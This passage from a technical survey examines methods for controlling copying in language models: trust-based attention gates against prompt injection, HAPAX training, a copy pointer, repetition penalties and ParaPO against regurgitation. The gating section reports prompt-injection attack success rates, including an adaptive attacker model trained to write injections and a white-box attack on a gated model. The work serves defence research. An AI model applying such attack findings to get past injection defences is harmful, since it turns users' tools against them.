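Their system labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. System prompts, user messages and the model's own output are trusted, while tool results such as web pages are usually untrusted. Each head then has a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for every pair of labels. If $c_i$ is the label of token $i$, the new attention weight is

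$$\tilde a_{ij}=\frac{g_{c_ic_j}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_k g_{c_ic_k}\,a_{ik}}.$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a user's request and a command in a web page. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights change from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.91 and 0.09.

Training changes only the gates, of which Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080. Each training example contains a user's instruction, an injected instruction, and a response to each. Training makes the model more likely to give the response that follows the user's instruction than the one that follows the injected instruction. The table shows Llama-3.3-70B's scores on three benchmarks in which a model uses tools to complete tasks. The first two columns of scores are for runs without an attack.

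| Benchmark | Tasks completed, no gates | Tasks completed, gates | Successful attacks, no gates | Successful attacks, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% | 58.5% | 23.1% | 0.9% |
| WASP | 66.5% | 62.2% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% | 18.3% | 18.5% | 1.4% |

The gates also held up fairly well against attackers who adapt. Shilov and colleagues trained another language model to write injections that would succeed against a particular target. The best attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the unprotected Llama model, 82% against SecAlign (a defence based on fine-tuning) and 1% against the gated model. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 97%, 85% and 10%. However, an attacker with full access to the gated GPT-OSS model could succeed 50% of the time with about three times the computing power that the unprotected model required.

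#### What the gates cost

The gated Llama model completed about half as many AgentDyn tasks as it did before gating, possibly because some tasks require a model to follow instructions it finds in data, such as the steps for installing a program. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a strict boundary between instructions and data is unsuitable for such tasks. The loss is avoidable, since SecAlign raised completion to 41.7% while letting 5.4% of attacks succeed.

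SecAlign did much worse in other settings. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama was given five worked examples in the prompt. It scored 56% without either defence, 55% with gates and 16% with SecAlign, which often made it answer one of the examples instead of the question. This comparison favours the gates by design, because the whole prompt was trusted. The gates change attention only when a head treats different labels differently, so a test without untrusted text is weak evidence of how well a gated model reads untrusted text.

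The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to warn its user about injections when it summarised emails. It flagged 11% of injections without the gates and 3% with the gates. Most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority had learned to attend more. When only the minority's gates were switched on, the model flagged 28%.

#### Whether the gates weaken copying

Shilov and colleagues don't report prefix-matching scores, so we don't know how the gates treat induction heads. They do show that heads need different treatment, because learned gates worked better than reducing attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head of GPT-OSS-20B. On AgentDojo, the model with learned gates completed 60% of tasks under attack, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded. Cutting every head's weight on untrusted tokens to about a quarter let the model complete 61% of tasks, but 11% of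 attacks succeeded. Cutting it to about a tenth lowered these figures to 51% and 1.5%.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to block commands in a document while still letting the model read it. It fits the view that obeying a command depends on more than copying its words. But the tests measure whether the model carries out a command, not whether it repeats one. A direct test of copying would put a random code in an untrusted page and ask the gated model to quote it.

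### Training a model to copy less

These methods all alter a trained model, whose parts have developed to work together. Another approach is to discourage copying from the start of training. *HAPAX*, the training method in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, does this by excluding from the loss any token that an induction head could have predicted. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

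The rule looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens. It leaves out the token at position $j$ if the pair ending there has already occurred, that is, if some earlier position $i$ satisfies

$$(x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j).$$

Take the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", and suppose that each word is one token:

| Position | Token to predict | Pair | What an induction head could promote | In the loss? |
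|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cat | the cat | no match | yes |
| 3 | saw | cat saw | no match | yes |
| 4 | the | saw the | no match | yes |
| 5 | dog | the dog | cat | yes |
| 6 | and | dog and | no match | yes |
| 7 | the | and the | no match | yes |
| 8 | cat | the cat | cat or dog | **no** |
| 9 | ran | cat ran | saw | yes |

The rule leaves out only the second "cat". It keeps the second and third "the" because a different word comes before each. The actual training data was 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, and the rule left out 31.7% of them.

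HAPAX stops rewarding correct copies and also trains the model not to copy. At every position that stays in the loss, the next token has never followed the current one before, so anything a simple induction head copies there must be wrong. At positions 5 and 9, for example, an induction head would promote the wrong word.

#### The effect on copying

The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX. They gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and had it predict the 25th. By the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than with ordinary training.

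A model trained on fewer tokens might copy worse for that reason alone, so the researchers also trained a control that left out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model scored 93.7%, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%, so it matters which tokens are left out. The gap was smaller by the end of training, which suggests that some copying returned later.

The HAPAX model also formed fewer induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token, as McDougall and colleagues' anti-induction heads do, compared with two in the ordinary model. We would expect this if training had penalized copying.

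#### The effect on other abilities

The main purpose of the study was to find out whether a model needs copying to learn from examples in its prompt. The researchers used 34 tasks whose answers can't normally come from the question, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained five worked examples. Sometimes an example happens to have the same answer as the question, so the researchers also ran a version that kept the correct answer out of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

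| Type of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing letters, counting | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole passages | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| **All 34 tasks** | **20.6** | **19.5** | **15.1** | **22.1** |

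The HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one in the standard version of the test and better when the answer was kept out. A model can evidently learn to use examples without copying much. The result held in a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models, where HAPAX scored 25.2% in the standard version and the ordinary model scored 23.0%.

The second version penalises copying, however, which partly explains the HAPAX model's lead. In one task, the model has to say which instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. The ordinary model scored 24% in the standard version and the HAPAX model 1%. When the correct answer was kept out of the examples, the ordinary model scored 0% and the HAPAX model 3.5%. Neither model had really learned the task. The ordinary model had probably been copying answers from the examples, which helps when one of them is right and hurts when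 all of them are wrong.

Accuracy fell most on tasks where the answer is in the prompt. The ordinary model was right 95% of the time when given three words and asked for the first, while the HAPAX model was right 19% of the time. Accuracy at picking out a person's name from a sentence fell from 72% to 20%. These tasks are simple versions of what people want from a model that reads documents.

HAPAX also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, its loss on new text was 3.76 (a perplexity of about 43), compared with 2.67 (about 14) for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the random control. Repeated phrases account for much of the gap, since the HAPAX model did better than the ordinary one on tokens that an induction head couldn't supply.

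A stricter version of HAPAX also left out near-copies, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%. But average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, just over half of the ordinary model's. Some of that drop may come from excluding training data that had little to do with copying.

#### Whether HAPAX prevents loops or regurgitation

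The researchers let each model continue 20-token prompts for up to 128 tokens, then had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 100 continuations per model. It rated 84% of the ordinary model's texts not fluent. It rated the HAPAX model's texts somewhat fluent 70% more often than the ordinary model's. In the published examples, the ordinary model soon starts repeating itself and the HAPAX model doesn't, but the researchers did not count loops or test for memorised training text.

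Because the training penalises copying, it would plausibly reduce loops. But a fluency score can rise for other reasons, and a few examples don't show how often loops occur. Running both models under greedy decoding and counting the loops would test this directly.

There is less reason to expect HAPAX to change regurgitation, because it leaves a pair of tokens out of the loss only when the pair recurs within one context. If the same document appears in the training data a hundred times, most of its tokens stay in the loss each time, so the model can still memorise them.

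### Why suppressing the attention pattern can fail

Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to suppress induction heads directly, first by adding a penalty to the loss for high prefix-matching scores. When they calculated the penalty on random sequences, the model changed its behaviour only on those sequences and still copied in natural text. When they calculated it on the training text, the scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy random tokens because its heads had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position.

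The researchers also tried erasing induction heads during training by resetting a head's weights to random values whenever its prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the training algorithm's record of recent updates to those heads, training stalled and the scores of all heads rose.

Models seem to learn some way to copy as long as copying lowers the loss. After any mitigation that involves further training, a model could therefore lose its recognisable induction heads but keep the ability to copy. Similarly, a low prefix-matching score shows that a head doesn't use the standard attention pattern, but the model may be copying in some other way.

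### Moving copying into a separate component

Instead of suppressing copying, developers could give it a component of its own. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a pointer that chooses earlier positions in the context and proposes the tokens found there. The rest of the model makes its usual prediction, and a gate decides how much weight each of the two gets:

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v)+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v),\qquad \lambda=c\,(1-s).$$

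The model sets $c$ through the probability it assigns to a special copy token. When nothing in the context fits, the pointer can still avoid copying by putting a share $s$ of its attention on a sink.

Suppose the context is *mip tov rul zeb mip* again. The model sets $c=0.8$ and $s=0.1$, so $\lambda$ is 0.72. If the pointer gives *tov* a probability of 0.9 and the rest of the model gives it 0.05, the combined probability is

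$$0.28\times0.05+0.72\times0.9\approx0.66.$$

With $\lambda$ set to zero, it would be 0.05.

Godey and Artzi built the pointer to improve copying. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without it. The largest models with a pointer could reproduce a random sequence almost perfectly at every length tested, while those without one got worse as the sequence grew. In models that can attend only to the last 256 tokens, the pointer raised the success rate for finding a seven-digit number in a long text from 14% to 99%. After fine-tuning, models with the pointer scored 1 to 5 points higher on average in mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The pointer required about 3% more computation.

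The rest of the network then developed fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi counted heads with an induction score above 0.3 on a short repeated sequence and found 4 in models with the pointer and 13 to 15 in those without.

#### Whether this makes copying easier to control

In principle, copying should be easier to control in a model with a pointer, because developers can read and change a single number, $\lambda$, at every step. In an ordinary model, they would have to find dozens of heads that may also do other work. With a pointer, they could lower $\lambda$ when a loop begins or stop the pointer from choosing positions in a confidential system prompt. They could also record $\lambda$ for each token as a rough guide to whether the model had copied it, which would help separate copied from recalled text in extraction tests.

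Godey and Artzi don't report tests of this kind, and switching off the pointer may not weaken copying without harming other abilities. Some induction heads remain and could keep copying with the pointer off. The rest of the network also trained alongside the pointer and may depend on it, so switching it off could do more harm than removing induction heads from an ordinary model. When the researchers stopped the pointer's training signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of the pointer's benefits disappeared, so the pointer evidently helps shape the whole model.

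In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions about documents that only the pointer could read. With five irrelevant documents mixed in, these models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy they had when the whole network could read everything, which suggests that the pointer alone can retrieve much of the information needed. The reverse test, setting $\lambda$ to zero and asking the model to repeat random tokens, would show how much copying is left without the pointer.

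Without such controls, better copying could make some failures worse. Godey and Artzi warn that their models may reproduce sensitive or copyrighted text from their input more faithfully. Loops might also become stronger, because each repeat gives the pointer another place to copy from, as it does for an induction head.

### Methods that don't target a circuit

Developers can reduce some of these failures without knowing what causes them. The simplest remedy for loops is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logit of any token that has already appeared. If a loop's next token has a logit of 5 and the best alternative has 3, subtracting a penalty of 2.5 lowers the first to 2.5, so greedy decoding picks the alternative and leaves the loop.

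The penalty applies just as strongly to correct repeats. According to Godey and Artzi, about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, have already appeared in the preceding few thousand tokens. Penalizing everything in the context would therefore often make the correct token less likely, including when it is part of a variable's name or a quoted figure. Limiting the penalty to recent tokens or long repeated phrases reduces this damage but may miss loops in which the repeated text is long. The sink-neuron patch instead helps a model keep repeating a word.

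For regurgitation, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, train a model to prefer a paraphrase to the original wording. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully. A larger model paraphrased each passage. Training then raised the probability of the paraphrase relative to the original. The table compares the result with an unlearning method that the researchers applied to a set of books:

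| Measure | Original | Books unlearned | ParaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages reproduced | 33.4% | 28.3% | 21.6% |
| Book passages reproduced | 15.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Overlap with a large web corpus in creative writing | 17.3% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| General knowledge | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics | 58.0% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Reasoning | 63.3% | 62.3% | 59.8% |
| Openings of well-known books and poems recalled | 26.5% | 17.0% | 1.5% |

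Unlearning reduced regurgitation of the chosen books but had little effect on other text. ParaPO reduced regurgitation on all three measures, even though the book passages were not in its training set. Its training passages had to be ones the model had memorised. When Chen and colleagues used random web passages instead, the rate for books fell only to 12.6%.

The main drawback is that the model can barely quote well-known works any more, even when a user asks it to. Its scores in knowledge, mathematics and reasoning also fell by 3 to 5 points, although Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly in mathematics and reasoning. The researchers did not test whether the model could still quote a passage that a user pasted into the prompt, but it should be able to if copying and recall are mostly separate.

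Chen and colleagues trained a second version that lets users ask for quotations, starting from Tulu 3 8B, a Llama-based model already trained to follow instructions. Its system prompt says either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", and the training reverses its preference against copying when the prompt says "Yes". They also mixed in general training examples to protect other abilities. With copying off, the model reproduced 7.6% of web passages, down from 19.9% before the training, but its recall of the well-known openings also fell, from 28.0% to 10.5%. With copying on, it recalled 27.5% of the openings. The memorised text is therefore still in the weights, and anyone who can change the system prompt can recover much of it.
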